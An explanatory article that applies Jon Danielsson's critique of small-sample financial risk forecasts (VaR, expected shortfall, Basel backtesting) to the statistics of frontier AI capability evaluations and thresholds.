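# Small samples and regulatory thresholds: Danielsson's critique of risk forecasts applied to frontier AI evaluations

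## What are risk forecasts, capability evaluations and thresholds?

Many rules require action once a measured number passes a fixed level. A bank supervisor may bar a trading desk from using its own risk model after too many bad forecasts, and an AI company may promise extra safeguards for any model that passes a test of dangerous skills. The measured number is an estimate of what the rule is about, and if it comes from a handful of observations, chance alone can put it on the wrong side of that level.

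In *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, surveyed the standard models for forecasting trading losses and argued against basing bank regulation on them. In a 2015 article, *Why is risk so hard to measure?*, he and Chen Zhou argued that forecasts made from the usual amounts of data are too uncertain for the decisions that depend on them. Both works concern banks. Judging whether their reasoning also applies to tests of AI models requires some terms from each field.

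### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

A bank that trades shares, bonds and derivatives can lose money when prices move, and two measures describe how large those losses could be. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a stated period, such as one day. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss when losses exceed the VaR. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, defines both similarly in the glossary in its *Market risk terminology*.

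Suppose a bank holds a portfolio worth $100 million and has a record of its gains and losses over the last 100 trading days. Sorted from the worst, the record begins with losses of $9 million, $5 million, $4 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million, and continues with smaller losses and gains. The 95% VaR is the loss that the portfolio exceeded on only five of the 100 days, which is $2 million. The 95% ES is the average of the five larger losses: (9 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3) / 5, or $5 million. At 99%, only one day may lie beyond the cut-off, so the VaR is $5 million and the ES is $9 million. (Conventions differ slightly on which ranked day marks the cut-off, and banks also use models more elaborate than a sorted list.)

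The 99% figures depend on only two extreme data points, which statisticians call tail observations. If the $9 million day drops out of the 100-day window and an ordinary day replaces it, the 99% VaR falls from $5 million to $4 million and the ES from $9 million to $5 million, even though the bank has not changed its portfolio.

Banks report these numbers because regulators use them to set capital requirements. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee introduced its first capital framework for trading losses in January 1996. The aim was to make banks hold a minimum amount of capital against movements in market prices, according to the Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Banks with supervisory approval could use their own models to calculate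 the requirement, which was based on the 99% VaR. A higher VaR meant that a bank had to hold more capital.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that the requirement was too low. It also drew attention to a defect in VaR, which is the same whether losses on the worst 1% of days are slightly above the cut-off or ruinous. The Basel Committee came to believe that this gave banks a reason to hold positions that look safe in normal conditions but lose heavily in rare ones. Its revised framework, published in 2016 and amended in 2019, uses ES at 97.5% instead, which is roughly equal to the old 99% VaR. The committee's rules require banks that use internal models to compute ES every day.

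Adoption has been slow. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 (2026), Canada and Japan had implemented the new standards by mid-2024, the UK expects to apply the part on internal models from 2028, and the US published a new proposal in March 2026 with no clear starting date. The EU will apply the standards from 1 January 2027, with three years of relief. Supervisors still use VaR under the new framework for backtesting, which compares a bank's forecasts with actual outcomes. A day on which the actual loss exceeds the VaR forecast is a violation. A correct 99% forecast should produce two or three violations in a trading year.

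### A model, 20 tasks and a 50% rule

The nearest equivalent to a record of losses for an AI model is a set of test results. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks. A task is one test item, and a trial is one scored attempt at it. The developer Anthropic uses these terms in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and calls the logic that scores an attempt the grader. The distinction between task and trial matters because a model's output varies from run to run, so the same model can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next.

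A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model could help attackers break into computer systems. Its staff write 20 tasks, each a program with a planted security flaw and a hidden string of text that only someone who exploits the flaw can read. The model gets one trial per task and passes by submitting the string. The company has promised not to release any model with a success rate of 50% or more until it has better safeguards. That 50% is a threshold, a level of measured capability or risk at which a rule requires some action.

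The model solves 8 of the 20 tasks, or 40%. The rule does not apply, and the company releases the model.

### Sampling error and confidence intervals

The company needed to know how often the model succeeds at tasks of this kind, but it measured only how often the model succeeded in 20 attempts. Sampling error is the part of the difference between these two rates that is due to chance. For example, a fair coin tossed 20 times has less than a one-in-five chance of landing heads exactly ten times.

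Luck affects the evaluation result in two ways, through how the model happens to perform on the day and through which 20 tasks the staff happened to write. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Running each of the 20 tasks 50 times would give a close estimate of benchmark accuracy, but it would not show whether another 20 tasks would have been harder or easier. Two models can also differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider set. A rule about danger presumably concerns the wider set, since attackers will not confine themselves to the company's tasks. NIST also finds that evaluators often report a single accuracy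 figure without making clear which kind they mean.

A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that indicates how large the sampling error may be. If the company repeated its evaluation many times with fresh tasks and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. This does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, although people commonly read it that way. That interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which requires an assumption about the likely values before the test begins.

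The usual calculation starts from the standard error, a measure of how much an observed success rate p typically varies from one sample of N trials to the next:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

With p = 0.4 and N = 20, the standard error is 0.11. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 percentage points, to either side of the company's 40%, so it runs from 19% to 61%. The 50% threshold is well inside this interval.

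Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because the method behind it tends to understate uncertainty in small samples. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, but here there are only 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show how the formula fails in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If the model fails every task, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. With one, two or three successes in 20, the interval extends below 0%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

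They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that is much more accurate in small samples. The choice of formula makes little difference for scores near the middle of the scale, such as 8 successes in 20, where the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%. It matters far more for scores close to 0% or 100%.

### False clearance and false alarm

The company's evaluation can place a model below a threshold it has crossed (a false clearance) or above one it has not crossed (a false alarm).

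Both errors are common with 20 tasks, if the trials are independent. A model whose true success rate is 60% will solve nine or fewer, and so escape the rule, about one time in eight. A model with a true rate of 40% will solve ten or more, and so trigger the rule, about one time in four. A model exactly at 50% should trigger the rule but fails to do so 41% of the time. A model with a true rate of 90% will escape the rule less than once in a million evaluations, so 20 tasks are plenty for that model. The accuracy a rule needs therefore depends heavily on how close the models are to the threshold, which nobody knows before testing them.

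It also depends on how much harm each mistake does. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write that missing a dangerous AI capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences. An evaluation that is too strict can needlessly hold back useful models, and it can also erode trust, so that people discount the warning when a real danger appears. Danielsson and Zhou likewise hold that both kinds of error can matter greatly when expensive decisions are based on risk forecasts.

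The two fields differ in how errors affect the outcome. A capital requirement rises and falls with the forecast, so a forecast that is slightly too low leaves a bank with slightly too little capital. The company's rule is all or nothing, so one more solved task, which moves a model from 45% to 50%, triggers the full consequence.

### Errors that more trials do not cure

More trials and more tasks reduce sampling error but not systematic error, which arises when a flaw in what the evaluators measure, or in how they measure it, pushes every result in the same direction.

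Suppose that four of the company's 20 tasks are broken, so that no model could pass them, and that the model's true success rate on sound tasks is 50%. On average it will solve eight of the 16 sound tasks, for a score of 8 out of 20, or 40%. To get a larger sample, the company writes 2,000 tasks by the same process, and again a fifth of them are broken. The score is still about 40%, but the interval has narrowed to between 38% and 42%, which excludes the true rate of 50%, whereas the interval from 20 tasks was wide enough to include it.

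Some evaluation tasks are broken. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computing tasks for AI agents, found a task whose instructions didn't say where to save a script, although the grader checked one particular location. Anthropic also reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a task after it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The company advises that when a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) scores 0% on a task over many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. A row of zeros may therefore not be evidence of safety.

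Scores can also be biased upward. Gekker and colleagues consider a test of whether a model can discover security flaws. If the flaw in the task appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a remembered solution, and if the model has internet access, it may look the flaw up. In both cases the score reflects the use of known flaws rather than the discovery of new ones. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking the flaw up but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

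Results also depend on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation lowers scores on every task, and running more trials with the same poor prompts does not correct this.

Daníelsson argues that prices behave differently in a crisis, when traders rush to sell the same assets, than in calm periods, when some buy while others sell. A bank's model fitted to calm years therefore gives little guidance about a crisis, and adding data from more calm years would not help.

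### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. A capability threshold, such as the 50% rule in the example, is a limit on what the model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for example on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

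Quantities that are closer to the harm are harder to measure. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training starts, so sampling error hardly arises, but compute is a very rough guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, and other industries set limits on it. The US aviation regulator, for example, holds that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. VaR and ES are also risk measures, since they attach a sum of money to a probability. Koessler and colleagues judge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds when deciding where to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

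Following that advice means relying mainly on evaluations. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, so a company can measure it perfectly and still misjudge the danger. Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds, provided experts who see the results can agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. Eight successes out of 20 would not meet that condition, because the interval runs from 22% to 61%. An expert who believes the model's true success rate is above 50% and one who believes it is below could both cite that result.

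## How inaccurate are financial risk forecasts at typical sample sizes?

The simplest way to check a VaR model is to count violations. Daníelsson did this for the 1990s in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, using daily prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, including the S&P 500, Hong Kong's Hang Seng, Microsoft stock, US government bonds, oil and the pound-dollar exchange rate. For each series he fitted a model to the latest 300, 1,000 or 2,000 days, forecast the next day's VaR and recorded whether a violation occurred, then moved the window forward one day and repeated the process. This gave him about 2,500 forecasts per data set on average, which should produce about 25 violations if the 99% forecasts are correct.

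He compared four common models. Historical simulation takes the VaR from a sorted list of past losses, as in the $100 million portfolio example. Extreme value theory fits a curve to only the largest losses. The other two are GARCH models, which update their estimate of volatility (the typical size of price movements) every day, so their forecasts rise in turbulent markets. The normal version assumes that returns follow a bell curve with the estimated volatility, while the Student-t version uses a distribution in which extreme movements are more likely.

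Daníelsson scored each model by its violation ratio, the number of violations divided by the number expected. A ratio above 1 means the model understated risk, and he suggests 0.8 to 1.2 as an acceptable range. The normal model's ratios ranged from 0.37 to 2.18 according to his text, although his table also lists 2.25 for Microsoft. With 25 violations expected, ratios of 0.37 and 2.18 correspond to about 9 and 55 violations. For the S&P 500 alone, the normal model's ratio ranged from 0.91 to 1.46 depending on the length of the window. The other models did only slightly better. Of the 72 ratios in the table, only 18 fall in the acceptable range.

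That range is rather strict. Because a count of violations has sampling error, even a perfect model would fall outside it about a quarter of the time. Over 2,500 days, a perfect model's ratio would usually be between 0.6 and 1.4. By chance, only three or four of the 72 ratios would fall outside this wider range. Half of them do, so sampling error doesn't explain most of the failures.

The forecasts also varied widely. With a 300-day window, the normal model's 99% VaR for the S&P 500 ranged from 1.05% to 7.52% of the investment's value over the decade. The largest one-day fall in that period was 7.11%. Daníelsson writes that it is not uncommon for VaR figures to double from one day to the next and then revert. During the Asian crisis of 1997, a GARCH forecast for the Hang Seng index reached 19%, mainly because the index *rose* by 18% after its main crash and these models treat large gains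 and large losses alike. Large changes in a forecast are not necessarily errors, since risk does change from day to day and a good forecast should follow it. But the shorter windows made the forecasts more volatile without making them more accurate.

Daníelsson regards his survey as a best case for the models, because he tested them on single assets, whereas a bank must forecast losses on a whole portfolio. He also acknowledges that a skilled risk manager could build a better model for a specific situation. The survey cannot show whether a forecast failed because the model had the wrong form or because it had the right form but too little data.

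### Forecasts from 300 days and from 5,000

In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, a revision of their 2015 paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) focus on the shortage of data. They use historical simulation throughout and examine how much its estimates would vary with a different random sample of days.

They use short samples because banks do. In an article for VoxEU, they put typical samples at perhaps one to five years of daily data, since new financial instruments and market changes make older data less relevant. Short samples and historical simulation are both still standard. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) gives one year, or about 250 trading days, as the usual benchmark for ES under the current Basel rules. It also cites a 2024 European Banking Authority exercise in which 71% of the banks that reported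 their VaR method used historical simulation.

Danielsson and Zhou began with US stocks from 1926 to 2014. They cut each stock's history into separate samples of 300, 1,000 or 5,000 days, which gave them 77,669 samples at the shortest length and 2,538 at the longest. From each sample they built many artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random, and they estimated the risk from each one. This technique, called bootstrapping, shows how much an estimate depends on which days were in the sample.

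They then ran a simulation using loss distributions they had chosen, so they knew the true risk. They drew 20 million samples for each case. The distributions had heavy tails, which make very large losses much more common than under a bell curve. The tail index, α, measures how heavy the tail is. Far out in the tail, the probability of a loss greater than x shrinks in proportion to x^−α. A loss twice as large is therefore 32 times rarer with an index of 5, about ten times rarer with an index of 3.31 (the average for the US stocks), and less than six times rarer with an index of 2.5.

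The table below shows their 99% intervals for VaR and ES, both at the 99% level. A value of 1 represents the sample estimate in the stock rows and the true value in the simulation rows. The number of tail observations is 1% of the number of days.

| Data | Days | Tail observations | VaR interval | ES interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | 300 | 3 | 0.65 to 1.49 | 0.63 to 1.28 |
| US stocks | 1,000 | 10 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.69 to 1.35 |
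| US stocks | 5,000 | 50 | 0.84 to 1.20 | 0.80 to 1.24 |
| Simulation, α = 2.5 | 300 | 3 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| Simulation, α = 2.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| Simulation, α = 2.5 | 12,500 | 125 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.84 to 1.31 |
| Simulation, α = 5 | 300 | 3 | 0.72 to 1.70 | 0.61 to 1.82 |
| Simulation, α = 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.82 to 1.29 | 0.75 to 1.40 |
| Simulation, α = 5 | 12,500 | 125 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 0.92 to 1.10 |

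If a trader holding a typical stock computes a VaR of $10 million from 300 days of data, the interval around that estimate runs from $6.5 million to $14.9 million. Twenty years of data narrow it to between $8.4 million and $12 million. In the simulation with the heavier tail, an estimate from 300 days could range from 39% below the true figure to nearly two and a half times that figure, and only the 50-year sample brought the estimate within about 10% of it.

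The intervals extend much further above than below, so a standard error, which is a single number for both directions, is misleading. For the heavier tail at 300 days, the standard error was 0.33, and a reader would not guess from it that estimates could reach 2.46.

Danielsson and Zhou conclude that forecasts based on a few hundred days of data "retain very little information content". Their own figures for stocks support a weaker claim. An interval of 0.65 to 1.49 is too wide to show whether a portfolio's VaR is $8 million or $12 million, but narrow enough to distinguish two portfolios when one is three times as risky as the other.

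### Why the count of tail observations matters

With 300 days of data, a 99% VaR estimate depends on about three of them. Historical simulation sets the VaR at the fourth-largest loss, which leaves three days, or 1% of the sample, beyond it. The other 296 days affect the estimate only by ranking below that loss. Danielsson and Zhou call the number of days beyond the cut-off k, and show in their Proposition 1 how the estimate's precision depends on k.

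First, the number of days in a 300-day sample with losses above the *true* VaR varies by chance. It averages k = 3, with a standard deviation of roughly √k, or 1.7, which is 1/√k, or 58%, of the average. About one sample in 20 contains no such day, and about one in 12 contains six or more.

The second step turns this error in a count of days into an error in money. Since the probability of a loss greater than x shrinks in proportion to x^−α, raising x by 1% lowers that probability by about α%. Conversely, an error of 58% in the probability is an error of roughly 58%/α in the size of the loss. This gives

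relative standard error of VaR ≈ 1 / (α√k)

or, squared, a relative variance of 1/(kα²), which is the form in the proposition. At the average tail index of 3.31 the standard error is 17% with three tail observations, 10% with ten and 4% with 50.

The total number of days affects the formula only through k. A bank with 300 days of data has only three observations of the losses that determine a 99% VaR. To halve the error, it needs four times as many tail observations, which takes 1,200 days at the 99% level. Alternatively, it can estimate a less extreme loss. At the 90% level, 300 days provide 30 tail observations, and the interval for the US stocks was 0.75 to 1.30, slightly narrower than the one for 99% VaR from 1,000 days. Danielsson and Zhou therefore propose estimating risk at the 90% level and scaling the result up.

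The proposition is an approximation that becomes exact only as k grows without limit, and it understates the standard error when there are few tail observations. For a tail index of 2.5 and k = 3, the formula gives a standard error of 0.23, whereas the simulation gave 0.33. At k = 125 the two nearly agree, at 0.036 and 0.04. The formula is therefore least reliable at the sample sizes banks use, where it makes their forecasts look more precise than they are.

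### When a 1% risk is really 2%

Danielsson and Zhou work an example to show what such errors mean in practice. A bank estimates its 99% VaR from 1,000 days, so k = 10. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lowest estimate that the data would not rule out is the true VaR multiplied by

1 − 1.96/(α√10) = 1 − 0.62/α

For a tail index of 3.31 this is 0.81, so the bank could report a VaR 19% below the true one. Losses will exceed this lower figure on more than 1% of days. Because of the shape of the tail, the probability is

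1% × (1 − 0.62/α)^−α

Danielsson and Zhou replace this expression with a simpler one, 1% × (1 + 0.62), which gives 1.62%. A forecast meant to fail on 1% of days may then fail on 1.62% of them, over 60% more often.

The simplification makes the problem look smaller than it is. It keeps only the first term of a series whose later terms are all positive. At the average tail index of 3.31 the full expression comes to 1.99%, and at 2.5 it comes to 2.04%. Even for a tail so thin that α is practically infinite it is 1.86%, so no tail index produces a figure as low as 1.62%. A bank with four years of data could expect five violations a year instead of two and a half, and its estimate would still be statistically compatible with the truth. (A bank that wants to underreport its risk can exploit the same latitude.)

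### Expected shortfall is usually less precise

Unlike VaR, ES depends on the size of the worst losses, which are the most erratic part of the data. In the simulation, ES had a wider interval than VaR in every case. With a tail index of 2.5 and 300 days of data, ES estimates ran from 0.42 to 3.42 times the true value.

A second proposition in Danielsson and Zhou's paper gives the relative variance of ES as 2(α − 1) / (kα²(α − 2)). This is 2(α − 1)/(α − 2) times the relative variance of VaR at the same level, a ratio that is always more than 2 and is about 3.5 at the average tail index. The gap is smaller under the Basel rules, because ES at 97.5% has two and a half times as many tail observations as VaR at 99%. The variance of ES is then about 1.4 times that of VaR for an average stock. The two are equally precise at a tail index of 6, and ES is more precise above that, but none of the US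 stocks had an index higher than 5.78.

Cryptocurrencies, whose prices are prone to extreme movements, show the same pattern. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026) compares VaR and ES at the 1% level with the expectile, a less common measure that also uses data from outside the tail. The VaR intervals were 11% to 51% wider than the expectile intervals, and the ES intervals were 122% to 184% wider.

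ES had a smaller standard error than VaR in one case, US stocks at 300 days (0.16 against 0.21). This is probably because the bootstrap can only reuse losses already in the sample. No artificial history can contain a loss larger than the worst of the 300 days, so with three tail observations the ES estimates bunch together below that limit. The simulation had no such limit because it drew new losses each time, and its standard error at 300 days was 0.56 for ES and 0.33 for VaR. With 1,000 and 5,000 days of stock data, ES again had the larger error.

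### Days that are not independent

The two propositions and the simulation results above assume that each day's loss is independent of the previous day's. Danielsson and Zhou call this the best case. In real markets, turbulent days cluster, so a 300-day sample may fall entirely within a calm spell. They also ran simulations with clustered volatility and report qualitatively similar results.

The Basel rules are concerned with losses over ten days, which reduces the sample further because 250 trading days contain only 25 separate ten-day periods. Daníelsson wrote in his earlier survey that estimating a one-in-100 event from 25 observations is "clearly an impossible task", and thought that at least 3,000 days would be necessary. Banks commonly get around this by using overlapping periods, such as days 1 to 10, then days 2 to 11. That produces a sample of about 250 again, but each period shares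 nine of its ten days with the next, so the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is far smaller.

Aichele and colleagues tested how overlapping periods affect estimates of ES at 97.5%, using simulations, 12 series of market data and 99 share portfolios. The overlap made the estimates both noisier and lower, so banks would hold too little capital. In the market data, losses exceeded the estimated capital about twice as often with overlapping periods as with non-overlapping ones, for all six estimators tested. Giving more weight to the worst losses reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. Regulators add safety factors to these estimates, so a bank's actual capital need not be too low by the same amount.

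### Do better models narrow the intervals?

Historical simulation ignores the clustering of volatility, which a GARCH model can use. Christoffersen and Gonçalves (2004), in *Estimation Risk in Financial Risk Management*, measured how much this helps. They simulated daily losses with clustered volatility and heavy tails, applied several models to 500 or 1,000 days of data, and compared each model's 99% VaR for the next day with the true VaR. They also computed a 90% confidence interval for each forecast.

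With 500 days of data, the typical error of historical simulation was 24% of the true VaR. The best all-round method for VaR was filtered historical simulation. It divides each past loss by the volatility estimated for that day, takes the cut-off from the sorted results, and multiplies it by the latest volatility. Its typical error was 12% with 500 days, half that of historical simulation, and 9% with 1,000 days.

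Filtering hardly narrowed the intervals, though. At 500 days, their average width was 42% of the true VaR for plain historical simulation and 39% for the filtered version. But filtering made them more reliable. The filtered method's 90% intervals contained the true VaR 91% of the time, compared with 60% for the plain method. With 1,000 days of data, the plain method's intervals were narrower but contained the true value 48% of the time, and 21% when volatility was especially persistent. The larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, as with the broken tasks in the hacking evaluation.

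The filtered method corrects for volatility, but its intervals stay wide because the worst 1% of 500 adjusted losses is only five days. The only way to get much narrower intervals was to assume the shape of the tail instead of estimating it. When Christoffersen and Gonçalves gave a model the exact distribution from which they had drawn the data, which no bank would know, the width fell to 23% and the intervals remained nearly accurate. A model that wrongly assumed a normal distribution had intervals about as narrow, but they contained the true VaR only 60% of the time.

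For ES, even the filtered method's intervals were too narrow, and contained the true value 75% of the time at 500 days. All these figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the GARCH-based methods, because the simulated volatility followed the equation those methods use, and volatility in real markets may not.

### Models that disagree

When nobody knows which model is right, the spread between reasonable models' forecasts gives some idea of the uncertainty. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) applied six widely used models to the shares of 439 large US financial institutions and to several market indices. Four of the models came from Danielsson's survey, and the other two estimate volatility as an average over past days. For each asset and day, the researchers divided the highest 99% VaR forecast by the lowest. This risk ratio would be close to 1 if all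 the models were accurate.

The average ratio was 2.26 across the individual stocks and 1.76 for the S&P 500. So on an average day, one of the six models might put the VaR of an index fund at $10 million and another at $17.6 million. The ratio was far higher in crises, peaking for the S&P 500 at 9.52 around the crash of 1987 and at 6.74 in the recession that began in December 2007. No single model accounted for the disagreement, since leaving out any one of the six kept the S&P 500's average ratio between 1.64 and 1.76.

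These ratios compare the highest and lowest of six forecasts, so they overstate the disagreement between two models picked at random. Part of the gap in a crisis also arises because the models react at different speeds. A GARCH forecast responds to a crash within days, while historical simulation with a 1,000-day window barely moves, because most of its data still come from the calm years. Danielsson and colleagues accept that this explains some of the gap, and that sampling error would keep the ratio slightly above 1 even if every model were sound. But sampling error with 1,000 days of data could not produce anything close to a ninefold gap.

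A bank that chooses between models by comparing their records on rare losses faces the same shortage of data. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated two standard statistical tests for ranking VaR and ES forecasts. At the most extreme levels, the tests had little power to detect models that underestimate risk. With two years of forecasts or less, the usual cut-offs for statistical significance were also unreliable, so a bank could easily keep the model that understates its losses.

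## Why did Danielsson object to using them in regulation?

Daníelsson thought risk models worked for banks' internal purposes, where a skilled risk manager can allow for a rough forecast, but he objected to basing regulation on them. His argument had four premises: the forecasts are imprecise, a bank can exploit a control rule it knows, a risk model breaks down once regulators rely on it, and the losses that VaR measures are not the disasters regulators fear. Unlimited data would remove the imprecision and close some of the loopholes, but the rest of his argument would still hold.

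### The traffic light test

Supervisors must check the forecasts that banks report, and they too have little data. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the standard check, known as the traffic light test. A supervisor counts the violations of a bank's 99% VaR over the last 250 trading days. A bank with four or fewer is in the green zone, and nothing happens. With five to nine it is in the yellow zone, where the supervisor normally raises its capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more violations put it in the red zone, where the increase is automatic.

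If violations are independent of one another, their number follows a binomial distribution. A correct model has a 1% chance of a violation each day, so the probability of a green result is

P(green) = Σ C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. This comes to 89.2%. For a model that covers only 98% of days, so that violations are twice as common as they should be, 0.02 replaces 0.01 and the chance of green is 43.9%. For a model that covers 97% it is 12.8%. The Basel Committee published the same figures in 1996, and the rest of this table follows from its numbers.

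| Days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test is good at catching a model that covers only 95% of days, but a model that covers 98% passes nearly half the time. A bank with 1,000 days of data can produce such a model through sampling error alone. The gap between 97% and 99% coverage is also larger in money than it sounds. The Basel Committee calculated that, if losses follow a bell curve, a VaR that covers 97% of days must rise nearly 25% to cover 99%. With the average tail index of US stocks, 3.31, it must rise about 39%.

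The Committee knew that the test was weak, and its document states that no single cut-off keeps both error rates low. If seven violations were enough to reject a model, supervisors would reject only 1.4% of correct models but would accept 37.5% of those that cover 97% of days. The Committee therefore included a yellow zone, in which the bank has to explain its violations. It did not regard the weakness as "a decisive objection", because it preferred a clear but imperfect rule to pure judgement or to a standard with no incentives. This reply is fair for large errors but less convincing for a bank that understates its risk by a fifth.

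### Underreporting room

Danielsson and Zhou asked how far below its true VaR a bank could report and still expect to stay green. They call this gap the underreporting room. Their approximate formula for the lowest safe report, as a fraction of the true VaR, is

(W(1 − p) / (l + 1))^(1/α) × (1 + z / (α√(l + 1)))

Here W is the number of days in the test, p the VaR level, l the largest number of violations that is still green, and α the tail index. z depends on how sure the bank wants to be of a green result, and is 1.24 if the bank wants the same 89.2% chance as a correct model. For the actual test (W = 250, l = 4) and a tail index of 4, the formula gives 0.84 × 1.14 = 0.96, so the bank could underreport by about 4%. Danielsson and Zhou put the figure at 5% or more. With a tail index of 3 and a 90% target for the chance of a green result, they find that the bank could underreport by 6% in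 a 250-day test and 2% in a 1,000-day test.

These figures can't be right for a bank that wants the same chance of being in the green zone as an honest one. The number of violations depends only on how often losses exceed the reported VaR. A bank that reports its true VaR has violations on 1% of days and is in the green zone 89.2% of the time, whatever the shape of its tail. If it reports a lower VaR, violations become more frequent and its chance of being in the green zone falls, so it has no room to underreport if it wants to keep the 89.2% chance. The formula shows some room because it uses a bell curve to approximate the fifth-largest of 250 losses, and that approximation is poor with so few tail observations.

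A bank can understate its risk by more if it accepts a somewhat lower chance of staying in the green zone. With an 80% chance, it can have violations on 1.24% of days. If its tail follows the power law exactly, that lets it understate its risk by 5% with a tail index of 4, and by 10% with an index of 2. If it let its violation rate double to 2%, it would still be green 44% of the time and avoid the red zone 97% of the time, while understating its risk by 13% with a tail index of 5 or 24% with an index of 2.5.

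Heavier tails make it easier for a bank to understate its risk undetected. Extreme losses are further apart in size, so the bank can lower its reported VaR a long way before losses exceed it on many more days. The perverse incentive that worried Danielsson and Zhou therefore remains after the correction. A bank that has decided to understate its risk by 20% and wants to avoid detection does best with a portfolio whose rare losses are enormous. Its senior managers need not intend this, since bonuses can lead traders to choose such portfolios anyway.

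A longer test would help. Under the Basel Committee's method for other sample sizes, a 1,000-day test would count up to 14 violations as green. A correct model would pass 92% of the time, and a model that covers 98% of days would pass only 10% of the time, down from 44%. But Danielsson and Zhou point out that the supervisor would have to wait four years to judge a bank's model. They also suggest testing VaR at 90%, where violations are far more common.

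### Loopholes that more data would not close

Banks can exploit VaR even without sampling error. VaR is a single point on the range of possible losses, and a bank can move that point without becoming safer. Suppose a bank's 99% VaR is $10 million and it wants to report $6 million. In Daníelsson's example, the bank buys some options and sells others, so that its moderately bad losses shrink and its worst losses grow. Losses now exceed $6 million on only 1% of days, so the reported VaR is accurate, but the bank has lowered its expected profit and increased its risk of a very large loss.

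VaR can also penalise diversification. Daníelsson takes an example from Marco Avellaneda in which a $100 bond has a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise pays $2. An investor who puts $10,000 into bonds from a single issuer has a 99% chance of gaining $200, so the 95% VaR shows no loss. If the investor spreads the money over 100 independent issuers, there is about an 8% chance that three or more default. Three defaults cost $300 and the other 97 bonds pay $194, so the 95% VaR is a loss of $106. The diversified portfolio is safer but has the higher VaR, even though every probability in the example is known exactly.

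The regulators' move to ES counters the options trick, because ES rises when a bank makes its worst losses worse. Danielsson and Zhou agree that ES is harder to manipulate. But ES is usually imprecise, and it is harder to backtest than VaR because a supervisor would have to compare a forecast average with another average estimated from a handful of bad days.

Another problem is that traders who must keep within a limit based on a risk model look for high returns at low reported risk, which leads them to assets whose risk the model underestimates. A column on VoxEU calls this error maximisation. Its example is the AAA-rated slices of bundled loans that banks sold before the 2007–09 crisis. These slices paid slightly more than AAA corporate bonds because many investors correctly thought them riskier, and the higher return attracted buyers who looked only at the rating. A small error in a model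 can therefore do great damage if many institutions have to use the same model.

### A corollary to Goodhart's law

In 1974, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed that any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes. Daníelsson added a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." In a 2000 version of the paper, Daníelsson had instead written "for its intended purpose", which would also have applied to banks' internal use of models.

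Daníelsson contrasts forecasts of financial risk with weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. A risk forecast affects what traders do, and therefore prices. In the Russian crisis of 1998, volatility rose sharply and many banks breached their VaR-based limits at about the same time. They sold risky assets together, which pushed prices down further and made buyers harder to find. Capital requirements that depend on risk can add to the pressure, because banks then have to raise money when it is hardest to get. He expected regulators to end up relaxing the rules in a crisis.

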